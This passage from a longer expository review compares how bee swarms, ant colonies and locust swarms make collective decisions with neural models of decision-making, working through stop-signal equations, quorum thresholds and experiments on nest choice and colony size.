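*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, 2009) applies the same analysis to colonies looking for a nest. The scouts that support each site correspond to a population of neurons, and the quorum to the threshold. The University of Bristol's press release, *Ants on the brain* (2009), presents this as the first theoretical link between colonies and brains, thirty years after Hofstadter's dialogue.

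*On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies* (Movahedi and Zamani, 2014) describes a comparison of three colony models, one for the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* and two for the honeybee. In one bee model, a scout can switch directly from supporting one site to supporting the other. In the second, it has to become uncommitted first. Movahedi and Zamani report that only the direct-switching model came close to the optimum in a biologically plausible way.

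A simplified case suggests why direct switching helps. Suppose every scout already supports site A or site B, in proportions a and b, and changes sides only after meeting a scout from the other side. If supporters of A win converts at rate r₁ and supporters of B at rate r₂, then

da/dt = (r₁ − r₂)ab

and it follows that ln(a/b) grows at the constant rate r₁ − r₂. Add a little noise to the scouts' judgements, and ln(a/b) behaves almost exactly like x in the drift-diffusion model. The quorum sets the threshold, so a quorum of 80% puts it at ln 4, or 1.39, and a quorum of 90% at ln 9, or 2.20. The argument depends on nearly all the scouts being committed. If many are not, the growth of each side also depends on how many scouts are still free to recruit, and the drift is no longer constant.

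Marshall and colleagues concluded only that colonies "may also be able to" decide optimally. Their result predicts how colonies should be organised if selection has favoured speed and accuracy, and it suggests that rock ants do not decide optimally. Movahedi and Zamani tried to show that they can. They pointed out that an ant can sense how crowded a nest is, and that once there is a quorum, ants carry their nestmates about three times faster than they can lead them. They added this faster transport to the equations but did not finish the proof that the new model is optimal. They also took laboratory work to show that ant colonies usually decide optimally, but reliably ending up in the best nest is a weaker achievement than doing so in the least possible time.

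Rock ants may rarely have occasion to compare nests. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, radio-tagged 752 ants in six colonies choosing between one good nest and two poor ones. Only 20 ants found the good nest, then a poor one, and then made another visit before there was a quorum. Of these, 11 returned to the good nest and nine went to the second poor one, as expected if they were not comparing nests. Twenty ants is a small sample, but most ants that found the good nest simply started recruiting.

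### How stop signals break a deadlock

Wald's test takes longest when the options are equally good, which is when the choice matters least. In the example with the dots, if neither direction is more common and the required lead is eight, the monkey needs 64 glimpses on average instead of 37. Choosing between two equally good cavities should be easy for a bee swarm, which has a limited supply of honey while it hangs from a branch.

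Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, start from the observation that an animal usually benefits from the value of what it chooses, and gets no extra reward for having picked the best. Their model includes a signal that a field experiment had recently documented in swarms. Scouts recruit others with the waggle dance, and they also give "stop signals" to bees that are dancing for a rival site, which is a form of cross-inhibition. Let a and b be the proportions of scouts committed to each site, and u the proportion still uncommitted. For two equally good sites,

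da/dt = γu − αa + ρau − σab

db/dt = γu − αb + ρbu − σab

u = 1 − a − b

Uncommitted scouts discover each site at rate γ, and committed scouts abandon their site at rate α. Recruitment, at rate ρ, requires a supporter to meet an uncommitted scout. Stop signals, at rate σ, require supporters of the two sites to meet. Pais and colleagues assume that bees discover and recruit for a site at rates proportional to its value v and abandon better sites more slowly, so they set γ = ρ = v and α = 1/v.

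To find out when the deadlock breaks, subtract the second equation from the first:

d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)(ρu − α)

The stop-signal terms cancel because each side loses the same number of bees to them. A small lead grows only if supporters recruit faster than they give up (ρu > α), which requires u > α/ρ = 1/v². Stop signals help indirectly by sending bees back to the uncommitted pool, where the side that is slightly ahead can recruit more of them.

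At the tipping point, u = 1/v², and the two sites share the remaining scouts, so a = b = (1 − 1/v²)/2. Abandonment and recruitment now cancel in the equation for a, which leaves γu = σa². Solving for σ gives the critical level of stop signalling:

σ* = γu/a² = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

σ* is 32/9, or 3.56, for two poor sites with v = 2, and 500/576, or 0.87, for two good sites with v = 5.

A swarm with σ = 2 will therefore treat the two cases differently. With the good sites, it ends up with 84% of its scouts at one cavity and 12% at the other, and chance decides which is which. With the poor sites, it settles at about 41% for each, and the other 19% stay free to look for something better. In one of Pais and colleagues' simulations, a swarm stuck between two poor sites moved to a third, better one when scouts discovered it later. If nothing better turns up, the bees could signal more. At σ = 5, the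 poor sites split 58% to 17%, which may or may not be enough for a quorum. If v is 1 or less, no amount of stop signalling breaks the deadlock. (The paper's introduction has the relation backwards at one point, where it says that stronger cross-inhibition raises the value that sites need. The formula and the simulations agree that it lowers it.)

Stop signals can harm the decision if one site is better than the other. At low σ the swarm has a single stable outcome, which favours the better site. Above a certain σ a second stable outcome appears, and noise can then carry the swarm to the worse site. Pais and colleagues also found that the model does not reach Wald's optimum, at least for the parameters they studied. Its trade-off between speed and accuracy looked much like that of the drift-diffusion model. But in some simulations, swarms with a second stable outcome decided faster than swarms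 with only one and were no less accurate, so the swarms with only one could not have been optimal.

The result for two sites also fails for three. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, showed that with the same parameters, a swarm cannot break a deadlock between more than two equally good sites. If a proportion c of the scouts supports a third site, the difference between a and b changes at the rate (a − b)(ρu − α − σc). Supporters of the third site give more stop signals to whichever of the other two is ahead, which reduces its lead. Reina and colleagues solved the problem by letting the strength of stop signals depend on the value of the site and by treating all signalling, dances included, as one quantity. The outcome then depends on the ratio of signalling to independent exploration. The ratio that guarantees a decision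 grows with the square of the number of sites, so a swarm may do well to consider only a few at once. The 2016 model is more relevant to real swarms because they find many more than two cavities.

### Laws of perception in a swarm

Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that the smallest difference people can detect is a roughly constant fraction of what they are comparing, a rule called Weber's law. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 will need a difference of about 10 grams at 200. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018) tested whether the newer bee model follows this law and two others, using simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000 bees and a quorum of 80%.

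Swarms choosing between two sites followed Weber's law: the difference in quality they needed to pick the better site three times out of four rose in proportion to the average quality of the sites. Small swarms needed a bigger difference than large ones. Swarms also decided faster when the sites were better, and their decision times followed a power law. Piéron's law describes the same pattern in people, who react faster to brighter lights and louder sounds.

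Both results follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. The rates of discovery, recruitment and stop signalling are all proportional to quality, and bees rarely abandon a very good site. Doubling the quality of both sites therefore doubles all three rates. The simulated bees do the same things in the same order with the same probabilities, only twice as fast. Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio between the two qualities, which is Weber's law, and the decision takes half as long, which is a case of Piéron's law. Reina and colleagues cite a proof that simple accumulators obey Piéron's law if they fill at a rate proportional to the stimulus.

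The third comparison is looser. According to the Hick–Hyman law, reaction time rises linearly with the amount of information a person has to process. In the classic experiments, this information was the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two options to four added as much time as going from four to eight. In the bee model, the time grew exponentially with the number of sites. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because harder tasks may require more information per option. But if the information per option can vary, almost any increase in time would fit the law.

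Nobody had tested these predictions on real swarms when the paper came out, and an earlier study of rock ants had looked for Weber's law without finding it. Reina and colleagues suggest that rock ants are under less pressure to decide well the first time, because a colony that splits between two nests can reunite later. Finding the law in bees would support the assumption that they signal in proportion to quality, but it would add little to the case that a swarm resembles a brain in other ways.

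### Memories made of head counts

Choosing a nest takes a colony hours or days, but brains and colonies also retain information for longer. Piñero and Solé (2019), in *Statistical physics of liquid brains*, compare how neural networks, ant colonies and immune systems do this. They describe all three in terms of attractors, states that a system returns to after a small disturbance.

In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in the brain, the attractors depend on the strengths of the connections between neurons. Each stored memory is an attractor, a pattern of active and silent neurons. When part of the pattern becomes active, the connections restore the rest. Piñero and Solé point out that attractors in liquid brains often depend on the sizes of populations instead. For example, when the bee swarm settles at 84% to 12%, the lasting state is the number of bees on each side, and it does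 not matter which bees have met. Immune memory works in a similar way. Cells that recognise an invader multiply during an infection, and enough of them survive for the body to respond faster the next time.

This difference limits what a colony can store. A hundred neurons have 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair can have a connection of a different strength. If a hundred interchangeable ants divide themselves among five trails, five numbers describe the arrangement, one count for each trail. Scent marks and the memories of individual ants add to what a colony can store, but the counts alone are unlikely to hold nearly as many separate memories as a network of connections.

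Piñero and Solé also suggest that some liquid systems use random fluctuations much as the cortex does, by staying close to a tipping point, where a weak signal can have a large effect. The bee model shows how this could work. When σ is near σ*, almost nothing pulls the swarm back to an even split, so a slight difference between the sites can determine which one it chooses. The swarm also becomes more sensitive to noise and takes longer to settle, so staying near a tipping point is useful only to a system that needs to react to weak signals.

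### Are ant colonies neural networks?

A series of papers from 2026 goes much further. Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026) claim in *Isomorphic Functionalities between Ant Colony and Ensemble Learning* that ant colonies are mathematically isomorphic to neural networks in training. Two structures are isomorphic if their parts match one to one and all the relevant relations carry over, so whatever is true of one is true of the other.

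The first paper in the series compared colonies to random forests, programs that average the outputs of many decision trees. If N estimates each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N. With r = 0.2, averaging the estimates of a hundred ants gives a variance 79% lower than that of one ant's estimate, and averaging a million gives a variance 80% lower. The formula is correct, but it holds for any equally correlated estimates, including the readings of a hundred thermometers in one room.

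The second paper deals with boosting, in which a program trains a series of simple classifiers, each concentrating on the examples the previous one got wrong. Fokoué and colleagues match this to recruitment by pheromone. But the two update rules differ in form and emphasize opposite outcomes. Boosting multiplies the weight of misclassified examples, while ants add pheromone to trails that have led to food.

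The third paper is about gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. The program calculates how its error L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and then shifts the weights so as to reduce the error. Fokoué and colleagues set this beside an equation for the strength τ of a colony's trails from one generation to the next, where F is the average quality of what the ants find:

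w → w − η∇L

τ → (1 − ρ)τ + γ∇F

∇ is the gradient, the direction and steepness of the change. The ρ in the second line is the rate at which pheromone evaporates. It has no counterpart in the first line, and it affects where learning ends. Suppose F is highest when a trail's strength τ is 10, and the gradient is 10 − τ. Gradient ascent on F stops at 10. With ρ and γ both at 0.1, the colony's trail stops at 5, where evaporation cancels reinforcement. Fokoué and colleagues match ρ to the learning rate η, although γ sets the size of each step.

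That problem is easy to fix, because programmers often make the weights of a neural network decay on purpose. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes what it needs to show, that the ants' signals average out to the gradient of F. For example, if two trails of strength 1 lead to sites of quality 0.9 and 0.6, and ants choose between them in proportion to their strength, the average quality is 0.75. Strengthening the trail to the worse site would lower F, so gradient ascent would weaken that trail. But ants in the model lay pheromone in proportion to the quality of the site they visited, so they strengthen both trails. The better trail still gains a larger share, which is a real similarity to learning but well short of an isomorphism.

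Fokoué and colleagues also trained simulated colonies and neural networks and plotted their learning curves, which nearly coincide. They concede that this match is not evidence, because they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes any two steadily rising curves look alike. None of the data come from living ants, and the equations have no term for how old wood ants pass their trails on to young ones.

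### What a shared equation shows

When the same equation fits a brain and a colony, the two may be following the same procedure. It is also possible that there are only a few ways to write down a competition between two sides. Work on networks by Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, gives some support to the second explanation. They adapted the equations of a Hopfield network so that a group of agents would decide as the bees do. Like an earlier model in *A Realization Theory for Bio-inspired Collective Decision-Making* (2015), their network has a tipping point at which an even split becomes unstable and two new outcomes appear, one for each option. Close to that point, both the network and the swarm obey the same equation:

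dy/dt = λy − y³

If λ is negative, y returns to zero and the group stays undecided. If λ is positive, y settles at either √λ or −√λ. Gray and colleagues explain that this form is generally expected when the two options are interchangeable and the even split loses its stability in one direction. So if a brain and a swarm both have this tipping point, the symmetry of the choice may be the only reason. The equation is still useful to engineers. Gray and colleagues used it to design a rule by which agents gradually increase their attention to one another, and proved that the rule leads the network to a unanimous decision. Other engineers have tried cross-inhibition in robot swarms.

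The separate terms of the bee model are not specific to decisions either. Pais and colleagues note that its equations have the form of chemical kinetics, so molecules in a single cell could carry them out. Epidemiologists also use the recruitment term ρau to describe how an infection spreads, with infected individuals in place of committed scouts and susceptible ones in place of uncommitted scouts, though an epidemic does not make decisions. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* uses similar equations for a single bee, modelling its choice to accept or reject a stimulus with two leaky accumulators.

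A more demanding comparison is to match the two models part by part.

| In the cortex model | In the bee model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence arriving (I) | Scouts discovering a site (γu) | Partly, because discovery slows as scouts commit themselves |
| Leak (ky) | Scouts abandoning a site (αa) | Closely |
| Inhibition by the rival (wy) | Stop signals (σab) | In name more than in effect |
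| Threshold | Quorum | Closely |

Brains and swarms are similar in outline at Marr's middle level, the level of procedures. Both use inhibition to settle a close contest, but they differ in an important detail, which is how inhibition widens the gap between the two sides. In the cortex model, the more active population suppresses its rival more than the rival suppresses it, so inhibition widens the gap directly. In the bee model with equal sites, stop signals take the same number of scouts from each side and widen the gap only by freeing more bees to be recruited.

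The outline was still useful. Pais and colleagues report that the parallel with neurons helped guide the search for the bees' mechanism, and the field experiment on stop signals then found that scouts inhibit one another. This is an example of Hesse's neutral analogy, and it supports the comparison between swarms and brains. It gives little support to the comparison between brains and computers, because the models came from statistics and the mathematics of changing systems, and none of them needs a program.

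Sulis (2023), in *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*, reverses the comparison by proposing insect colonies as stand-ins for nervous systems. An experimenter can watch every ant and the whole colony at once, which is impossible with a human brain. Sulis thinks nervous systems have far more in common with colonies than with computers, but does not claim that nervous systems and colonies behave identically. A colony could be a good stand-in for studying thresholds, where the models match closely, but judging by the table, it would be misleading for studying how inhibition works.

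### Going out for the evidence

The simplest cortex models also leave out the search for evidence that every colony has to carry out. In the experiment with the dots, evidence about both directions reaches the monkey's eyes at a steady rate, whichever answer it is leaning toward. A colony learns about a cavity only when a scout visits it. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, the British funding agency's record of a grant for Marshall's later research, describes this as a difference between colonies and some neural models. It also calls the contrast a "false dichotomy", because brains often have to seek out evidence too, as when a person looks back and forth between two objects.

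That seems right, but it means that neither kind of system is as simple as the drift-diffusion model. If 30 scouts visit site A and ten visit site B, the colony collects three times as much evidence about A because A was already ahead. This makes underestimates harder to correct than overestimates. Scouts that overrate a cavity attract more visitors, who can correct the mistake. If the first scout underrates one, few others may go there, and the colony may never find out. The grant's researchers planned to look for the best way to sample and decide at the same time, possibly by combining Wald's test with Gittins indices, a method for working out which uncertain option is most worth trying next. An animal can check an object it has neglected by moving its eyes, but a swarm has to wait for another scout to fly to the site and back.

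## Experiments on insect colonies and other animal groups

### Stop signals in a bee swarm

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) looked for cross-inhibition in bee swarms because models of the cortex rely on it. They already had a candidate in the stop signal. A honeybee that meets danger at a food source goes home and butts her head against bees dancing for that source while vibrating briefly. One signal has little effect, but several usually make a dancer stop. The researchers wanted to know whether scouts choosing a nest also use the signal, and which bees they aim it at.

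They first filmed scouts on five swarms. In close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 23 received stop signals, and these bees stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. In another 109 dances, the signals clustered near the end, even when the dance was long. If scouts had just become more likely to receive signals the longer they danced, long dances would have included many signals in the middle. The signals therefore probably caused the dancers to stop.

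For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and set out two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow, then followed dancers with a camera and a microphone. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and 24 from scouts of their own. Once the swarms had decided and were preparing to fly, the bias disappeared, with 185 signals from rivals and 210 from scouts of the same box. Seeley and colleagues think that stopping every dance at this stage helps bring all the scouts back before the swarm leaves.

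Two more swarms had only one box to consider. The bees in these swarms signalled much less while they were deciding, when there was no rival site to suppress. Stop signals reached 26% of their dancers, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes. After the decision, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two.

This result is a success for the comparison with brains, which led to a specific prediction about who would signal to whom. The prediction could easily have been wrong, because scouts might have signalled at random or only against bad sites. Here they signalled even though both sites were equally good. However, the experiment was small, and nobody tested whether the swarm would stall if the bees were prevented from signalling, so the claim that stop signals break deadlocks still depends on the equations.

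The brain models were also a poor guide to the details. In the colony model that had come closest to the theoretical optimum, scouts switch directly from one site to another. That model stalls between equal sites if scouts lose interest even slightly, as real scouts almost certainly do. Foraging bees may be more like neurons than scouts are. *Hive Minded*, a study of stop signals in the hive, found that the signals reduced both dancing and the pheromone that dancers release, and that they probably came from bees that didn't know the food had changed. In Seeley's main experiment, by contrast, nearly all the signals came from scouts that had visited one of the boxes themselves.

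### Choices that mislead a single ant

A lone worker of the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* will choose a new nest if biologists destroy her old one and leave her with brood to move. Biologists can therefore give one ant and a whole colony the same choice.

One test of rational choice uses decoys. If an animal likes nests A and B equally, adding a third nest that is clearly worse than B should not change that. People and other animals often break this rule, because the third option makes B look better. *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, in Scientific American, describes how Edwards and Pratt offered 26 ant colonies two nests that they chose about equally often. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest similar to B but even brighter inside, because these ants dislike bright nests. The decoys did not change the colonies' preferences. In *Emergence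 of group rationality from irrational individuals in ants*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave the problem to single ants, and the decoys did change their preferences.

ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'* describes another experiment by the same two researchers, who offered ants either two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable. Lone ants chose well between two nests, but with eight they picked a good one only 50% of the time, which Science News notes is no better than chance. Colonies did equally well with two and eight. Each ant in a colony visited only one or two nests, so none had to keep track of many.

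The colonies may succeed because each ant can finish judging a nest without considering the other nests. Sharing the work among many units is not enough to explain their success, since a brain shares its work among many neurons and still suffers from overload. If the ants' separate judgments are the reason, colonies do well on these tests because they differ from brains in this respect.

Ant colonies do not always choose nests better than single ants do. In 2013, Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues let ants choose between a dark nest and one whose brightness they adjusted. When the two were nearly the same, colonies were more likely than lone ants to choose the better one, but when the difference was large, lone ants did better. Recruitment can explain both results. Ants that join a nest recruit others to it, so a small difference in quality grows into a large difference in numbers. The same process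 can commit a colony to the worse nest if more ants join that nest early on. According to National Geographic's report on the experiment, colonies also put less effort than lone ants into comparing the options, which sometimes leads them to choose the worse one.

The time ant colonies take to choose a nest is harder to reconcile with models of brains. The drift-diffusion model, which tracks the difference between two options, predicts that decisions should be slowest when the options are almost equal. Lone ants do take longest when nests are similar, according to earlier research that *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) summarises, but colonies take less time.

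### Tug of war or horse race

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested two models of choice from research on vertebrates. In the tug-of-war model, the brain compares the options directly and decides when the difference between them is large enough. Comparing takes time, so choosing between two options should take longer than accepting one. In the sequential choice model, from research on birds, the brain assesses each option independently and chooses the first to reach a threshold. Adding an option should then shorten the wait, because the added option may reach the threshold sooner.

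Suppose a colony with only a good nest available takes 60, 90 or 120 minutes to move, with equal probability, and a colony with only a poor nest takes 80, 110 or 140. The averages are 90 and 110 minutes. If both nests are available and the colony moves to the one whose process finishes first, it chooses the good nest two thirds of the time, after an average of 80 minutes. It chooses the poor nest only when that process happens to be quick, after an average of 90 minutes. This model therefore predicts a larger reduction in average time for the poor nest (20 minutes) than for the good one (10 minutes).

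The researchers gave lone ants and colonies a good nest, a poor nest or both. The nests differed only in entrance size, and the good nest had the smaller entrance, which these ants prefer. The decision ended when all the brood was in the new nest.

| Comparison | Tug of war predicts | Sequential choice predicts | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nests against one nest of either kind | Slower with two | Faster with two | Slower | Faster |
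| Choosing the poor nest against having only that nest | Slower with two | Much faster with two | No clear difference | Faster |
| Choosing the good nest against having only that nest | Slower with two | Slightly faster with two | Slower | No clear difference |

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that lone ants fit the tug of war better and colonies fit the sequential choice model better. The evidence is stronger for lone ants. Colonies with two nests usually chose the good one, which they also accept faster when it is the only nest, so they would have looked faster in the first comparison even without a race. The same bias would make lone ants look faster with two nests, but they were slower. The best evidence for a race between nests is that colonies chose the poor nest faster when a good one was available, but they chose the poor nest in only about 18% of the trials with two nests.

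These results complicate the claim that a colony decides like a brain, because whether it does depends on the model of the brain. Bee scouts inhibit their rivals. Sasaki and colleagues note that such inhibition could slow a colony's decision when it has two options, but they did not find this delay in ants. They do not rule out inhibition in ants, because a related species sometimes marks poor nests in a way that deters nestmates. Still, bees and ants may need different neuroscience models, even though both recruit nestmates and wait for a quorum.

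### Choosing well without comparing

An ant colony may be able to choose the better of two nests without any ant comparing them. Colonies can choose a good nest 120 centimetres away over a poor one 30 centimetres away. Biologists used to explain such choices by supposing that ants compare the nests or hesitate longer before recruiting nestmates to a poor one. In the model that Robinson and colleagues tested, each ant has a fixed standard. If a nest seems to meet it, she accepts the nest. Otherwise, she forgets it and keeps searching.

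The simulated ants differed in their standards and made errors in judging quality. With the values the researchers chose, an ant accepted a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%. If each visit is equally likely to be to either nest, 76% of the ants will eventually settle on the good one, and recruitment can then widen the lead. In simulations of the experiment with the distant nest, as in the experiment with real ants, most ants that first found the good nest stayed with it, while those that first found the poor one sometimes stayed and sometimes moved on.

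The rule also helps explain why decoys fail. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* (2017) simulated groups whose members could only accept or reject an option. Adding an inferior third option changed some members' choices but not the group's preference between the other two. Larger groups could also detect smaller differences, because they were more likely to include a member whose standard fell between two similar options. These members resemble the McCulloch and Pitts neuron, which responds only if its input passes a threshold, but the explanation does not depend on this resemblance.

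But lone ants do seem to remember nests. In the example, an ant with no memory would need an average of 4.2 visits to accept the poor nest if it were the only one, and 1.3 to accept the good one. The average of these is about 2.7, but with both nests available she would need only two. Lone ants in the 2018 experiment were instead slower with two nests, and Sasaki and colleagues take this as a sign that they remember the nests they have visited. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (2014) accepts that ants can compare nests, but notes that their behaviour during a move can be explained without this ability. Both findings could hold if ants can compare nests but seldom need to when nestmates share the search. Robinson and colleagues' explanation also applies mainly to nests that differ a lot, so it leaves open how colonies do so well when the difference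 is small.

### How colony size changes the response

In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) looked for a collective version of a sensory threshold, the stimulus level at which an animal responds. They used colonies of clonal raider ants, which have no queen and reproduce without mating, so the workers were genetically matched. All the workers were about a month old. Every two hours, the researchers warmed the arena floor from 26 °C to a higher temperature for 15 minutes. They counted a response if at least 90% of the ants were outside the nest together for 30 seconds.

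Colonies of 36 ants had a threshold for leaving of about 34.1 °C. Near that temperature, some ants became active within the first few minutes, apparently each reacting to the heat on its own. Over the next five to ten minutes, either almost all the ants left or the colony settled down again. Ants that would have left if they had been alone stayed if the others stayed.

The researchers then tested colonies of 10 to 200 ants and found that larger colonies left at higher temperatures. Two familiar ideas about groups don't explain this result. If a colony averaged its members' estimates of the temperature, a larger colony would leave at the same temperature as a smaller one, but more consistently. If any ant could raise the alarm, a larger colony would leave at a lower temperature, because it would be more likely to include a sensitive ant.

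Gal and Kronauer explain the result with a model of excitation and inhibition like those for networks of neurons. Active ants excite the rest, and resting ants calm them. Let m be the share of ants that are active after the first few minutes, N the number of ants, and Jₚ and Jᵣ the strengths of excitation and inhibition. If excitation depends on the share of active ants and inhibition on the number of resting ones, the two balance when

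Jₚm = NJᵣ(1 − m), so m = NJᵣ / (Jₚ + NJᵣ).

The colony leaves if a large enough share of its ants become active, and this share rises with colony size. If Jₚ is 50 times Jᵣ, more than 17% of the ants must become active in a colony of ten, more than half in a colony of 50, and more than 80% in a colony of 200. If the temperatures at which individual ants become active average 34 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, these colonies will leave at about 32.1, 34 and 35.7 °C.

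The assumption about numbers is plausible. Ants may excite one another by touch, and an ant in a crowded nest can touch only so many neighbours, while a calming pheromone would build up in the air as the number of ants grew. But the researchers chose this assumption after seeing the effect of colony size, and they have not identified either signal. The comparison with neurons suggested the balance of two forces but did not predict which way the threshold would move. If a pheromone in the air is responsible, ventilating the nest should make large colonies leave sooner.

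The evidence about colony size is weaker for honeybees. Bell, Hsiung and colleagues (2021), in *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, predicted that bees in small colonies would respond less to stop signals, because they receive more of these signals and may get used to them. The researchers pressed a vibrating probe into the comb next to dancing bees in six colonies, which had between 88 and 2,160 visible bees at different times. The signals shortened dances more in large colonies than in small ones, as predicted (p = 0.04), but this difference appeared when the cutoff between small and large was 1,200 bees and not when it was 1,000 or 1,500. The researchers let the colonies grow and shrink naturally, so something else that changed with size could have caused the difference.

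Gordon found a similar pattern in harvester ants when she disturbed colonies by putting toothpicks in the workers' way, blocking trails and interfering in other ways. In her World Economic Forum essay, she writes that as the disturbance grew, older and larger colonies were more likely to concentrate on foraging, while younger ones reacted more. No ant lives longer than a year, so the ants in older colonies were no more experienced. Gordon suggests that large colonies are steadier because their ants meet more nestmates. But these colonies grow as they age, so the observation cannot separate the effect of size from that of age.

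### Ants and people with the same puzzle

*The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends using puzzles that animals can attempt either alone or in groups to measure how intelligence changes with group size. Ants allow this comparison because they retrieve small loads alone and large ones together, whereas it makes little sense to give a neuron and a brain the same puzzle.

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) had longhorn crazy ants and people manoeuvre an awkwardly shaped load through narrow openings, in a puzzle built at several scales. According to IFLScience, the ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or 80, and the people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. In some trials, the researchers restricted communication between people so that, like the ants, they had to coordinate mainly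 through the load.

Larger groups of ants did better at the puzzle than smaller ones, while people who could not communicate freely did worse in groups than alone. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of people who could talk did about as well as their average member and no better than their best. People outperformed ants on average, and Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person finds the puzzle easier than a large group of ants does. The experiment therefore shows that ants gain more than people from working together.

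Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a short-term memory that no single ant has. When many ants pull the same way, the group keeps moving in that direction for a while, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. A physicist could call this persistence rather than memory. Calling it memory is useful if it leads to further tests. For example, if the memory lies in the shared direction of pull, it should disappear when the ants let go of the load, regardless of what each ant remembers.

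More recent experiments on the same species suggest that the benefit depends on how hard the task is. Popular Science reports that groups of nearly every size got through easy mazes, but larger groups were far more efficient in hard ones. The load's weight increased at the same rate as the number of ants, so strength alone does not explain the larger groups' advantage. This agrees with the experiments on nest choice, in which colonies had the advantage only when the decision was difficult.

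### A neural model inside each locust

Physicists often model flocks and swarms as particles that follow simple rules. In the best-known version, the Vicsek model, each particle takes the average direction of its neighbours, with some error. When the particles are dense enough, the errors average out and the whole group suddenly starts moving in the same direction. Earlier laboratory experiments on young desert locusts seemed to show this sudden change.

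In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (2025), Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues tested the explanation in the field and in virtual reality. In Kenya in 2020, they clipped the antennae of some locusts, painted over the eyes of others and put them back among marching swarms. Locusts without a sense of smell still marched with the swarm, but blinded ones moved in random directions. In the laboratory, a locust walked freely among projected images of other locusts. This let the researchers change how many neighbours it saw without changing how well those neighbours were aligned, which is hard to do with a real swarm.

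The locusts followed the virtual swarm more closely when it was better aligned, but the number of neighbours made no significant difference. A new analysis of the earlier laboratory data gave the same result. The researchers also tested whether locusts simply turn with whatever pattern moves across their eyes. Locusts reared alone turned with moving dots at least as readily as locusts reared in groups, yet they did not march with the virtual swarm.

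In one experiment, a locust stood between two parallel swarms marching in the same direction. Most of the 50 locusts tested turned towards one swarm or the other, almost at right angles to the march. If they had been copying their neighbours' direction, they should have marched alongside the swarms.

Sayin and colleagues explain this with a ring attractor, a model of how an animal's brain represents direction. The neurons form a ring, each representing a direction around the animal. Each neighbour excites the neurons for its direction, creating a peak of activity. Nearby neurons excite one another, while distant ones inhibit one another. If two neighbours lie in similar directions, their peaks merge and the animal heads between them. If the directions are far apart, one peak suppresses the other and the animal follows one neighbour. Locusts walking behind two virtual neighbours behaved in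 both ways, depending on how far apart the neighbours were. In simulations, many animals following this rule formed a marching swarm.

Competition through inhibition explains how a bee swarm chooses a nest and how a locust chooses a direction, but the inhibition acts between animals in the bees and between neurons in one animal in the locusts. Someone who thought of a locust swarm as a brain would have looked for inhibition between locusts, which the model doesn't need. Researchers have not yet found the locust neurons responsible, so the evidence for the ring comes from behaviour. This evidence counts much more strongly against the alignment rule, though only for this species. The tank experiments with golden shiners show that fish can also move together by attraction.

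### Memories that no ant holds

Gordon disturbed harvester ant colonies in the same way for several days. Each disturbance directly affected only one group of workers, but others also changed what they were doing, because ants decide whether to work partly by how often they meet ants with other tasks. After the disturbances stopped, the colonies went on behaving as if the disturbances were continuing. Ants had changed tasks and moved to other parts of the nest, and their pattern of meetings took time to return to normal.

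Gordon compares this to memory in a brain, which depends on changes in how neurons stimulate one another. The comparison is partly right, because in both cases a past event changes which ants or neurons influence which others. But the change in the colony consists partly of ants being in different places, whereas neurons can strengthen or weaken a connection without moving. An experimenter could test whether the memory lies only in the ants' positions by returning them to their old places, which should erase it if so.

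A colony can also keep information outside its members' bodies. In the Stanford interview, Gordon describes turtle ants, which forage along tangled branches in the Mexican forest and choose their way at each junction by following pheromone left by other ants. Harvester ants do not use such marks for foraging, because the seeds they eat are scattered and they have little reason to send nestmates to one place. Even among ants, there is no single counterpart to memory in a brain, so a biologist studying how colonies retain information would need to examine both the ants and any marks they leave.

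### Where colonies and brains differ

A scout bee uses her own brain to identify which dancers to inhibit. Before giving a stop signal, she follows a dancer for about three circuits of the dance. She then has to recognise that the dancer is advertising another site. Seeley and colleagues do not know how she does this, but she may use the dance itself or an odour. An inhibitory neuron does not need this recognition step, because it acts on whatever cells it is connected to. Treating the scout as a neuron therefore leaves out the step that makes her inhibition selective.

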